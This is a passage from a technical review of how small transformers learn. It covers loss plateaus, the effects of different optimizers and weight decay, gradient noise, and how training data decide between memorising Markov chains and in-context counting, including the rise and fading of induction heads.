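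The exponent is informative because the learning rate was fixed. With plain gradient descent and fresh data, the average update doesn't depend on the batch size B, so the exponent would be 0 if noise had no effect. If noise dominates Adam's divisor, the useful part of each step grows as the square root of B, which gives an exponent of −0.5. The measured −0.37 lies between these values, so the divisor alone could account for it. The lookup task's exponent was about −1.4 between batch sizes of 32 and 128, which needs further explanation.

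### Adam compared with plain gradient descent

Adam's divisor can greatly shorten a plateau when the gradient is small but consistent. Without noise, the divisor is about as large as the gradient itself, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. For the earlier loss ½(1 − xyz)², with all three weights starting at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent needs about 98,000 steps to bring the weights to one half, while noise-free Adam needs fewer than 500. Noise reduces this advantage because it keeps the divisor large even when the average gradient is tiny.

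Zucchet and colleagues compared the two optimizers on their regression task, using a transformer with one layer and one head. They tuned each learning rate by hand, arriving at 0.005 for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 0.0001 for Adam. The plateau lengths fitted these formulas, where d is the dimension of the vectors and T the sequence length:

- SGD: 6.42 × d^1.44 × T^1.07 steps
- Adam: 1.45 × d^1.31 × T^0.57 steps

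For d = 64 and T = 128, the plateau is about 460,000 steps long with SGD and 5,400 with Adam. Quadrupling the sequence length made the plateau 4.4 times as long with SGD but only 2.2 times as long with Adam.

The exponent of T for SGD is close to the theory's value of 1, which assumes gradient flow. This suggests much of the mismatch between the theory and ordinary transformers comes from Adam. Comparing SGD with Adam does not isolate the effect of noise, because both used random batches. In the toy model, though, SGD closely followed the noise-free equations, so noise made little difference there.

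Gibson and colleagues' theory of Markov chains predicts how the time before the switch to pair counting grows with sequence length. The prediction held in a standard transformer trained with SGD and a relative position code, but the theory does not capture the effects of more sophisticated optimizers and position codes.

The optimizer seems to matter less for which stages occur. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* reports the same sequence of stages with SGD as with AdamW. Gradient noise was probably low in the AdamW runs, because each batch contained 3,000 of the 9,000 training sequences. The paper does not report how the optimizer affected the waiting times.

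### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running sum of the gradients and adjusts that sum so that all its singular values are close to 1. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix acts in one direction, so Muon moves the weights about equally far in every direction the gradient contains, including weak ones. This might help at a plateau, where the useful signal is weak.

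Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, derive escape times for Muon and AdamW near a strict saddle. They assume that the useful gradient has low rank and is spread over many weights, and that the noise rarely takes extreme values. Under these assumptions, Muon accumulates the signal in a time proportional to 1/(ηλ) times a logarithm, then escapes in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the matrix. For AdamW, the theorem gives a wait of at least the order of √D, where D is the number of weights in the matrix. AdamW has this wait because it scales each weight separately, and the signal in any single weight is much weaker than the noise.

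The comparison between Muon and AdamW is not quite even. Long and colleagues count Muon as having escaped once the weights are a certain distance from the saddle. For AdamW, they require a learning rate low enough that noise does not carry the weights that far before the signal does, and this requirement produces the dependence on D. In the introduction, they also give AdamW an escape time proportional to D itself, which is longer than their theorem supports.

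It also overstates the weakness of older methods by describing the escape time of perturbed gradient descent as polynomial in the dimension. Jin and colleagues' bound grows only as a power of the dimension's logarithm.

The main limitation for plateaus in attention models is the assumption of a strict saddle, which excludes the high-order saddles that arise from products of three or more small weights. Muon also cannot amplify a gradient that is exactly zero, as at a switched-off head.

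### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and in the product model this can turn a saddle into a minimum. Suppose the loss near a simpler solution falls by Guv, and training adds a penalty of ½γ(u² + v²). If u and v are equal, they grow at the rate G − γ instead of G. With G = 0.12, a γ above 0.12 would keep the network at the simpler solution. If the loss falls by G times a product of three weights instead, any positive γ creates a local minimum at zero, because for small weights the penalty is larger than the reduction in loss. Three equal weights grow only if they start above γ/G, which is 0.083 for G = 0.12 and γ = 0.01.

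AdamW avoids much of this problem because it applies the decay separately, after scaling the gradient. Without noise, the gradient moves a weight by about η per step, while the decay moves it by only ηγ times the weight's size. This fits the experiments on incremental learning, where the decay of 0.01 could shrink a weight by at most 6 percent over the 2,000 training steps. The paper reports that removing the decay made almost no difference.

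In other tasks, weight decay can end a plateau. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. Every update used the full training set, so there was no mini-batch noise. The network fitted the training pairs after about 250 steps, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed close to chance for much longer and then rose abruptly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

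The network took longer to generalise when weight decay was weaker. Averaged over three seeds, it took 8,900 steps with a decay of 1, 38,150 with 0.3 and 147,167 with 0.1, so the wait was roughly proportional to the decay to the power of −1.23. The learning rate was 0.001, so if nothing opposes it, a decay of 1 shrinks weights by a factor of e in 1,000 steps, and a decay of 0.1 does so in 10,000. As a multiple of this shrinking time, every wait was between 9 and 18. That would make sense if the network had to lose most of its memorised solution before it could generalise.

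Without any decay, none of three runs generalised within 50,000 steps. Yang takes this as evidence that the network needs decay to leave the plateau, but the runs with a decay of 0.1 took about 150,000 steps to generalise, so the runs without decay were too short to show whether the network would eventually have left.

Yang's theory also gives little reason to think that the network itself was at a saddle. Its theorem concerns a clustering model attached to the network's internal vectors, and the saddle is in that model's loss. The appendix explains the escape time with an equation that contains random noise, although these runs had no mini-batch noise. The experiment does show that a plateau can end abruptly without mini-batch noise, but this plateau was in test accuracy and came after the training loss had already fallen, unlike the plateaus in Markov tasks.

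### An experiment that varies only the noise

No published experiment on Markov or n-gram data seems to change only the gradient noise. Sahasrabudhe suggests several ways to isolate the effect of noise in the lookup task, such as adding random noise to the gradient or measuring how much of the mini-batch noise falls in the escape direction. Sahasrabudhe also suggests accumulating gradients over several batches before each update, but this is equivalent to using a larger batch, so it would not separate noise from the amount of data per step.

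A good test could use the two-layer transformer and Markov chains of Edelman and colleagues. All runs would start from the same saved network, taken from the middle of the unigram plateau, and use plain SGD with the same learning rate. The average update would then be the same in every condition at any given setting of the weights. The conditions would differ only in the noise:

- very large batches, for example 65,536 sequences instead of 64, which reduces the noise by a factor of 32;
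- ordinary batches of 64;
- very large batches with added noise that is equally strong in all directions and has the same total size as the noise from ordinary batches;
- the same added noise with the component along the escape direction removed.

The explanations predict different results when one measures the wait in updates:

| Explanation | Very large batches | Ordinary batches | Added noise in all directions |
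|---|---|---|---|
| Strict saddle | leave | leave at about the same time or slightly sooner | leave sooner if the weights start very close to the saddle |
| Local minimum | do not leave | may leave | may leave |
| Noise holds small weights near zero | leave soonest among the natural batches | leave later | may leave sooner, because this noise does not vanish with the weights |

The added noise may help by pushing the weights along the escape direction. If so, removing the noise's component in that direction should eliminate most of the benefit.

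The test would need many more runs than the lookup experiments. If the standard deviation of the wait across runs is 30 percent of its mean, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference between two conditions requires about 35 runs of each. The networks are small enough to make this practical. Repeating the test with Adam would require fixing its divisors at the same values in all conditions, because otherwise changing the noise would also change the size of the useful steps.

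## How training data decide which solution is learned and whether it lasts

In the main experiments of Edelman and colleagues, every training sequence came from a new Markov chain, so memorising transition probabilities did not help the network. It could only progress from counting single tokens to counting pairs. When the training sequences come from a limited set of chains, the network can instead store each chain's transition probabilities in its weights, identify which chain produced the current sequence, and use the stored probabilities to predict the next token. Storing and counting can both fit the training data, but only counting works on chains outside the training set.

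### Storing chains or counting transitions

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, call these two approaches retrieval and inference. Each can use either single-token or pair frequencies, so there are four methods. Both use the context, but retrieval uses it only to identify a stored chain.

Suppose a network has stored two chains over the same two symbols. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.9 in the first chain and 0.1 in the second. The current sequence has ten transitions, five from each symbol, and four of each five are repeats. This sequence is 9^6 (about 530,000) times more likely under the first chain than under the second, so retrieval gives a repeat a probability of about 0.9. Counting pairs in the sequence, with one added to each count, gives a repeat a probability of 5/7, or about 0.71.

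If the sequence came from the first stored chain, retrieval already gives the right probability, and counting would need many more tokens to get as close. If it came from a new chain that repeats with probability 0.7, the estimate from counting approaches 0.7 as the sequence grows, while the estimate from retrieval stays at 0.9.

With more states, retrieval can even get worse on new chains as the context grows. The network averages over many stored chains when the context is short, then settles on the most similar one as the context gets longer. Park and colleagues calculated that when chains have many states, the most similar stored chain predicts a new chain less accurately than the average of all the stored chains.

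A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how much better retrieval is than counting on the training chains. For ten-state chains with uniformly random rows, a transition's log-probability is on average about 0.9 higher under the true chain than under another random one. Identifying one chain out of 64 takes a total difference of about ln 64, or 4.2, so five to ten transitions are usually enough. After 400 tokens, each state has appeared only about 40 times, and the loss from counting is still about 0.08 above the minimum.

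### How many chains it takes

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains. Each 512-token sequence was new, so the network could memorise the chains but not the sequences. They trained for about 108,000 steps with AdamW.

They used two tests to tell the methods apart. In the first, they shuffled the context, which destroys the pair frequencies but keeps the single-token frequencies, so a network that counts pairs should predict much worse. In the second, they checked whether the network's predicted transition table was closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of new random chains, as it should be if the network uses retrieval.

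Networks trained on few chains settled on retrieval, while those trained on many went from counting single tokens to counting pairs. In networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped sharply when the training set reached 64 chains. With more than 64 chains, the networks predicted new chains almost as well as the ones they were trained on.

Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between storing the chains and counting pairs. Above the threshold, the time until pair counting appeared in their experiments did not depend on the number of chains. If storing more chains takes longer, pair counting should appear first once there are enough chains.

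Data diversity alone does not guarantee that a network learns to count. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* varied the number of 30-state chains from 1 to 10,000 and the network width from 8 to 512. Wide networks memorised small sets of chains and switched abruptly to counting when the set was large. On large sets, networks of width 32 or less learned neither the chains nor a general method.

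In the same experiments, some networks were trained on just one chain, with its 30 states renamed at random in every sequence. They predicted new chains about as well as networks that saw a new chain in every sequence. Renaming the states produces up to 30! (about 2.7 × 10^32) different transition tables. Training can therefore work even when all the tables are rearrangements of one another, as long as there are too many to memorise.

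Park and colleagues first gave every network the same total computation, so wider networks trained for fewer steps. At width 256, pair counting appeared only once the set reached 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as at width 64. When every network trained for 10,000 steps instead, the wider ones seemed to generalise better. Park and colleagues think this was because larger networks learn more per step.

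With two-state chains, even a training set of 2,048 chains almost never led to inference. Park and colleagues suggest that such small transition tables are easy to store. Retrieval and inference are also harder to tell apart here, because retrieval works well on new chains too. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so with 2,048 stored chains, a new one typically differs from the nearest stored chain by only about 0.01.

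### Memorising labels or copying them

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a similar choice in a classification task. Each sequence lists eight items, each followed by its label, and ends with a target item whose label the network must predict. The items are noisy versions of class vectors. Each class keeps one of 32 labels throughout training, so the network can memorise each class's label. It can instead copy the label of a matching item, because the context normally contains at least one item from the target's class.

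Reddy measured memorising by testing the network on sequences that were unlikely to contain a matching item, and copying by testing it on new classes with random labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. He trained it with plain SGD and ran every experiment with six random seeds.

| Change in the training data | Copying from context | Memorising labels | Likely reason |
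|---|---|---|---|
| more classes | increases | decreases | there is more to memorise |
| more variation within classes | increases | decreases | classes are harder to recognise |
| more context items from the target's class | increases | decreases | there are more labels to copy |
| class frequency inversely proportional to rank | occurs | occurs for common classes | rare classes keep the loss high until the network can copy |

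When class frequencies fell more steeply with rank, the rare classes contributed too little to the loss for the network to learn to copy. The network also ended up memorising whenever some sequences had no guaranteed match, because copying cannot solve those sequences.

Reddy suggests that the network learns the two solutions independently. Once either brings the loss close to zero, there is almost no gradient left to improve the other. The solutions would then compete to reduce the same error, even if they shared no parts. A network can also learn both if the data require it, as happened when Reddy added sequences containing new, randomly labelled classes to the ordinary training data.

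The ability to copy improved slowly at first and then abruptly. Reddy followed four progress measures during training:

- the first layer's attention from each token to the previous one;
- the second layer's attention from the target to the correct label;
- the probability of predicting any label that appears in the context;
- the second layer's total attention from the target to all the labels in the context.

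The last two rose during the slow phase. The network had learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The first two rose at the abrupt transition, when an induction head formed.

To find out which changes mattered, Reddy replaced the attention layers with three trainable numbers and kept the classifier. One controlled attention to the previous token, another matching, and the third a general preference for labels. This minimal model had the same abrupt transition, even when he fixed the preference for labels at zero, so a network does not need this preference to form an induction head. The two remaining numbers and the classifier also reproduced the effects of the training data.

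A still simpler model explains the abruptness. It assumes that one context item matches the target. Let N be the number of items in the context and L the number of labels. The number a controls first-layer attention, b controls matching in the second layer, and c is the strength of the classifier. The loss is

log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)),

where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c e^y/(e^y + 2N) and y = b e^a/(e^a + N).

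All three numbers start at zero, where only c has a nonzero gradient. The loss initially falls with c at a rate of (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)), or about 0.044 for L = 32 and N = 8. As c grows, the model learns to exclude labels that are not in the context, and the loss moves from log 32 towards log 8. A larger c gives b a stronger gradient, and once b is positive, a has a nonzero gradient too. The output therefore learns before attention does, as in most of the models whose weights are all trained together.

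If the context contains every label, L equals N and the initial gradient on c disappears. In the minimal model with eight labels, only two of six seeds learned to copy. The full network also learned to copy reliably only when L was larger than N. Guessing among the labels in the context is therefore a helpful intermediate solution in this task. In Markov chains, by contrast, extra data suited to single-token counting delayed pair counting.

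### A shortcut through position

A network can also store the answer's position. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which a special trigger token appears twice. The network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is the same as the token after the first. In training, ℓ irrelevant tokens came before the first trigger and its answer, and another ℓ came between that pair and the second trigger. The answer was therefore always at position ℓ + 2 in an input of 2ℓ + 3 tokens.

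An induction head finds the answer by locating the earlier trigger, while a positional shortcut attends to the midpoint regardless of where the trigger is. Both give perfect training accuracy, but the shortcut fails when the two gaps have different lengths.

Which one the network learns depends on what Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the probability of gap length ℓ, the ratio is

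R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths.

With a single gap length, R is 1. If the lengths from 3 to 8 are equally likely, R is 0.27, and for lengths from 13 to 18 it is 0.20. Longer gaps therefore help even if the range is no wider.

The ratio comes from the first gradient step on the attention weights. Each gap length has its own shortcut, which links one final position to one midpoint, and the strength of that link is roughly proportional to q(ℓ)/ℓ. The induction head uses the same content link at every length, so the contributions from all lengths add up. If there are several possible trigger tokens, each requires its own content link, which divides the signal among them.

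Kawata and colleagues prove that, with n possible triggers, the network generalises to all gap lengths if R is below some constant divided by n, and fails on some sequences if R is above another constant divided by n. The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the previous token's identity as part of its input. The model is trained with one large step on the output weights and then one on attention, so the proof does not show whether longer training would remove a shortcut. Both solutions already predict every training answer correctly, so the training data give little reason to expect that it would.

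Kawata and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer transformers with AdamW, updating all the weights together. More varied gap lengths again improved accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps, although the transition was less sharp. Repetition shortened plateaus in the work of Zucchet and colleagues, but if the answer's position is repeated, it may also reduce accuracy when positions vary.

The theory also gives a way to reduce R while keeping the gaps short. If gap lengths start at 1 and are equally likely, they have to extend to about 12,400 to bring R down to 0.1. Lengths from 1 to 10 are enough if each length's probability is proportional to the length.

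### Choosing the graph from the context

In the hidden-graph task of Nichani and colleagues, the graph stays fixed and the transition table changes. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead keeps the table fixed throughout training and changes the distance from each token to its parent between sequences. The parent may be one, two or three tokens back, for example. The network can store the table, but it has to work out the distance from the context.

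They describe a three-layer solution:

1. At each position, the first layer attends to the candidate parents in proportion to how likely each would be to produce the current token. Suppose symbols repeat with probability 0.9, the current token is A, the previous one is B, and the one before that is A. If the parent can be one or two tokens back, the two candidates get weights of 0.1 and 0.9.
2. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence, separately for each distance.
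3. The third layer selects the distance with the highest average and copies the token that would be the next token's parent. The output layer then looks up that token in the stored table.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained both disentangled and ordinary transformers with Adam, using five symbols, sequences of 128 tokens and fresh batches of 256 sequences. Three-layer networks did about as well as picking the distance with the highest likelihood. Two-layer networks failed with every tested combination of one or three heads per layer, and adding layers beyond three did not help. The trained first and third layers closely matched the proposed solution, but the second layer's pattern differed somewhat, perhaps because there are many ways to collect the same evidence.

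Counting every combination of the last three tokens would also reveal the rule eventually, but five symbols give 125 combinations, so a sequence of 128 tokens has only about one example of each. Choosing among a few stored distances needs far less data, but a model that does this cannot select a distance it has not stored.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove for special cases, such as when there are only two candidates, that no other distance has a higher expected weight than the true one. They support the general claim with simulations, but it is not fully proved.

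### Why in-context learning can fade

A network that has learned to use the context can later lose this ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained a query image and eight labelled images, three of which showed the same character as the query. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either copy the query's label from the sequence or memorise it.

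The standard network had 12 layers and trained on 1,600 characters with 20 images each. To test copying, the researchers randomly gave characters new labels of 0 or 1. Accuracy on this test rose and then fell, even though the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new experiments ran for up to 50 million steps.

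The decline occurred at every network depth tested, and also with inputs made from the token vectors of a language model. More characters led to a higher peak and a slower decline. With the total held at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each preserved copying better than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Making some characters more common delayed the peak, but if the imbalance was too strong, the network never learned to copy. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

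Park and colleagues saw a similar reversal with Markov chains, mostly when the training set contained between 32 and 1,024 chains. With 128 chains, the error on new chains fell after about 600 steps, when an induction head formed, and later rose again. This is probably because retrieval gives a lower loss on the training chains than counting does. The model learns counting first because it is quicker to learn, but the gradient continues to push the model towards storing the chains.

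To track the change, Park and colleagues fitted the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four methods' predictions. They used only training chains to fit the weights, yet the weights also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. This is good evidence that one method replaces another, but weaker evidence that the methods compete inside the network, because the weights must sum to 1 and any weight can rise only if another falls.

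They also checked whether the feedforward layers stored the training chains. For each row of a transition table, they picked the neuron whose output was most similar. With four training chains, the average KL divergence was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for new ones, which suggests that the layers did store them. With 64, the figures were 0.11 and 0.13, so this test is only weak evidence of memorising in the case where the reversal matters most.

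Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold, above which counting lasts. Below it, the time from when pair counting appeared to when retrieval replaced it grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance would make counting last about four times as long. They suggest that above the threshold, the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve the chains. Close to the threshold, the predicted time is extremely long, so a finite training run cannot by itself show that counting is permanent.

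Reddy saw no such reversal in his small networks. He suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set. His items also had new random noise each time, while the image experiments reused the same pictures.

### Solutions that share parts

One solution can also help another to form. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model had eight heads per layer and was trained on 12,800 characters, with two labelled images before each query. Its final solution was a hybrid. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use this knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context.

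Suppose character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25. A test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, with X as the query. Copying the label from the matching image gives 25, while the hybrid solution gives 24. The network's answers matched copying early in training and the hybrid solution later. Both solutions were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

The second layer did nearly the same job in both solutions, comparing the query with information stored at each label and copying the best match. While the network relied on the context, the first layer copied the preceding image's information into each label's position. Later, each label attended to itself instead. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first layer then converted the label into a typical image of its character, but they could not verify this directly.

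Swapping weights between stages of training supports this account. When the researchers put the second layer and output weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer and input weights at a particular stage, the network stopped changing its strategy. The switch therefore took place mainly in the first layer.

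To test whether the shared second layer helped, they trained networks on sequences with random labels, a task that only copying can solve. A network trained from scratch got stuck on a plateau. A network learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were fixed at their final values from the ordinary run. But that run had gone through a copying phase, which could have shaped those weights.

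They therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid solution could solve and copying could not. This network's second layer also enabled copying, but only when taken after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. This is the strongest evidence here for shared components, because copying could not have helped the donor network solve its training sequences.

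The two solutions still compete. The hybrid-only network temporarily learned to copy if the researchers switched it to ordinary data early in its training, but it never learned to if they switched it later.

Singh and colleagues summarise these effects in a small model with the loss

(copying error + μ) × hybrid error + α × conflict.

Each error depends on a product of three vectors. Both solutions share two of them, so learning one solution helps the other. Each solution has its own third vector, and the conflict term penalises having both third vectors at once. Copying is faster to learn because its third vector has 20 entries, while the hybrid's has 160.

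The constant μ determines whether copying lasts. If μ is zero, perfect copying makes the product zero, and the hybrid solution no longer has a gradient. If μ is positive, some loss remains even with perfect copying, so the hybrid continues to improve, and the conflict term then displaces copying.

In the real task, copying may leave some loss because the matching image shows the same character in different handwriting. The researchers therefore used the same image in the context and the query. Copying then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the model than the similar loss curves, because the researchers had chosen the model's settings to produce a reversal. But identical images also make copying easier to learn, so the experiment changed the speed of learning as well as the remaining loss.

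The Markov chain results of Gibson and colleagues also suggest shared parts, but in the first layer. In their networks, this layer attends to the previous state both when the network counts pairs and when it uses pairs to identify a stored chain. For counting, the second layer does the matching step of an induction head. For retrieval, it averages broadly over the sequence to build a summary of the chain, which the final feedforward layer uses to select the stored probabilities. They identified these circuits by measuring attention and removing connections one at a time, but this does not show that learning one solution speeds up learning the other.

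## What changes inside the model before the loss drops

A flat loss curve shows that a network's predictions are not improving, but its weights may still be moving towards the solution. In Nichani and colleagues' theory, the first layer learns the whole graph while the loss hardly changes. In Sahasrabudhe's lookup task, the selector began to affect the network before the loss dropped. If attention generally improves during a plateau, researchers should be able to measure the improvement and shorten the plateau by supplying the missing attention pattern.

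### A moving sum

Gopalani and Hu (2025) did both in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. In their main task, the network receives 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and must produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input in the same position and the input before it. If the inputs begin 5, 9, 14, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6.

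The network had one layer, with a single linear attention head (without a softmax) and a feedforward layer. Training used Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and drew a fresh batch of 256 sequences at every step, so the network could not memorise examples.

The loss barely decreased between about step 50 and step 150, then dropped quickly. During this plateau, the network got the first output right and most of the others wrong. The network also learned partial solutions to other tasks. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, it first learned whether the sum had a fifth digit. When putting its inputs into a specified order, it first learned to output the right numbers in the wrong order.

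Gopalani and Hu tracked three more quantities during training:

- Attention progress is the share of all attention (in absolute value) that falls on the relevant positions. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell, and much of the rise came during the plateau.
- Repetition frequency is how often an output equals the next one. It reached about 0.8 within the first 50 steps, although only about 6 percent of neighbouring outputs are equal in the data.
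- Cosine similarity measures how nearly parallel the final hidden vectors at different output positions are, with 1 meaning exactly parallel. Leaving out the first output, it rose to about 0.95.

Repetition and similarity fell again as attention improved, before the large drop in the loss. The plateau was therefore not idle time.

A network that cannot yet find the relevant numbers does best by predicting nearly the same distribution at every position, and nearly parallel hidden vectors produce such predictions. The researchers always took the most probable token as the output, so even a tiny preference for one token would make the network repeat it. This suggests that the repetition and the parallel vectors are symptoms of the plateau. Showing that they prolong it would require preventing them without changing attention.

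### Supplying the attention pattern

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention determines the length of the plateau by multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the start made the network converge sooner, and the similarity of the hidden vectors peaked briefly at about 0.6. Starting the multiplication at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer, and the outputs kept repeating throughout.

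Multiplying the attention by 10 also makes the loss ten times as sensitive to the underlying scores, so it changes the gradient as well as the attention pattern. Another experiment avoids this problem by taking the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network, fixing them, and training the remaining layers from random starting weights. The network learned much faster, without a significant plateau. The query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends, were enough to produce this speedup. Adding the value and output matrices sped up learning only slightly more.

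Starting a new network with the trained feedforward layer did not remove the plateau, and neither did starting one with the trained embeddings and output layer. These results are good evidence that attention is the bottleneck in this task. The feedforward result is the weakest evidence, because that layer had learned to process vectors produced by different embeddings and attention weights from those in the new network.

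The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues behaves similarly, according to a calculation that is in neither paper. With 512 positions and 64-dimensional vectors, its loss normally takes about 5,600 time units to fall by 80 percent. If the output weight starts at its final value, the same fall takes about 530 time units, and the loss is still flat for most of that time. If attention starts at its final value instead, the fall takes about 50 time units and begins at the first step, with no plateau.

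Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. One reason in the moving-sum task is that neither of the two relevant numbers helps much alone, as in the exclusive-or example from the section on several heads. The best prediction without any input has a loss of 2.83 for each sum. Knowing one number rules out only a single value, which lowers the loss to 2.77, while knowing both lowers it to zero. The plateau was much shorter when the network only had to reverse its input, and very brief when it had to copy it. This fits the explanation, because each output in those tasks depends on just one input.

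### Softmax as a suspected cause

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) had attributed similar plateaus to the softmax. In its main task, each image contains two handwritten digits and two items of clothing. If the digits match, the network has to classify the clothing at the top right; otherwise, it has to classify the clothing at the bottom left. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the network has to learn to use the digits without a direct training signal for doing so.

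A seven-layer transformer learned to classify clothing, but for a long time afterward it picked one of the two items at random. Seven of ten runs learned to use the digits, after an average of 207 passes through the data. In a separate test with 3,000 passes, every run succeeded.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal vectors of a network that had not yet learned the rule. The probes could identify the digits at every layer, but not which item the network should classify. The network therefore had the information it needed but did not combine it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, urge caution about what one can conclude from the presence of information in a network, and this result is a clear example of why caution is needed.

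The stuck network gave the digits little attention and spread it evenly. In the first layer, the gradients on the query and key matrices were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those on the value matrix, and they came mostly from the clothing. This is partly because the softmax weakens the gradient from positions with little attention.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the softmax. A transformer normally divides its attention scores by a fixed number, the temperature, which was 8 in this network. Lowering the temperature from 8 to 1/3 makes attention 24 times as sensitive to the unscaled scores. With this change, all ten runs learned the rule, after 67 passes on average. An existing method called NormSoftmax divides by the spread of the scores whenever that is smaller than the usual temperature, and it reduced the average to 28 passes.

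NormSoftmax also helped on other tasks. RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, made its sudden improvement earlier in training. GPT-2 reached higher accuracy on an image task it had to learn from labelled examples in the context.

A softmax can prolong a plateau, but plateaus also occur without one. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to rule out the softmax as the cause, and the plateau remained, though it was longer with a softmax. Multiplying attention by other weights is enough to slow the start of learning.

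Small gradients are only part of the problem. Rescaling them worked in all ten runs of the main task but in none of the four runs of a harder version, in which digits and clothing could swap places within each row. NormSoftmax worked in three of four runs on the harder version, though with so few runs the difference could be chance.

### Parts that form smoothly on their own

Tracking attention during an ordinary training run shows which changes happen together, but not which one is delaying the others. To investigate this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping, in which they set some of a network's internal activations to ideal values throughout training and observed how the rest of the network learned.

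In one experiment, each sequence contained two labelled images and a query image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to copy the right label from the context. A two-layer attention-only transformer first plateaued at a loss of log 2, where it guessed between the two labels in the context. The loss then dropped as induction heads formed.

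For the clamping experiments, the researchers used only one second-layer head, which was enough to reproduce the plateau and the drop.

| What the researchers supplied | How the loss behaved |
|---|---|
| nothing | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| first-layer attention to the previous token | almost the same |
| all of the first layer's work | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
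| copying the chosen label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| the first layer's work and copying | nearly exponential decline |
| attention to the correct label | exponential decline from the start |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting parts cause the sudden drop: the first layer's copying of the previous token, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. The example ½(1 − xyz)² from the section on plateau length behaves the same way. Fixing y and z at 1 reduces the loss to ½(1 − x)², and x then approaches 1 exponentially from the first step.

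Each part forms smoothly only when the rest of the solution is already in place. In ordinary training, the parts speed each other up and can all appear suddenly. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by saving the network at intervals during an ordinary run and measuring how well each saved copy would do if its other parts were perfect. These measurements changed abruptly, even the one for the copying step, which had declined smoothly in the clamped run. Singh and colleagues therefore class such progress measures as correlational, even when computing them involves altering a saved network.

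The clamped runs also showed why some data delay the drop in loss. More image classes slowed the matching step but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

The researchers clamped activations because fixing trained weights gave misleading results. When they fixed a new network's first layer at weights from a trained network, it learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random seed. Trained parts evidently suit the network they came from, which may be why the trained feedforward layer in Gopalani and Hu's test didn't help.

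Redundancy also complicates experiments on finished networks. Several heads in the full network had become induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point because the weaker ones made up for it, even though the strongest head reached 98 percent accuracy on its own. Removing one head at a time would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that none of them mattered much.

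### Whether suddenness depends on the measure

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many gains in ability look sudden because of how ability is measured. Suppose a network must produce 16 tokens and gets credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, 90 percent accuracy per token gives a fully correct answer 19 percent of the time, while 50 percent accuracy gives one about once in 65,000 tries. Steady improvement on single tokens would then show up as a long stretch of near-zero scores followed by a sharp rise.

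This objection does not explain the plateaus in Markov chains or moving sums, because those plateaus appear in the cross-entropy loss, which has no such threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw rapid changes in continuous measures. Gopalani and Hu averaged accuracy over positions, so each correct output counted toward the score.

The objection does contain the more general point that learning can look sudden in the loss while the weights change steadily. In the earlier example ½(1 − xy)², if the two weights start small and equal, their logarithm rises at a constant rate throughout the plateau and doesn't change suddenly until learning is almost complete.

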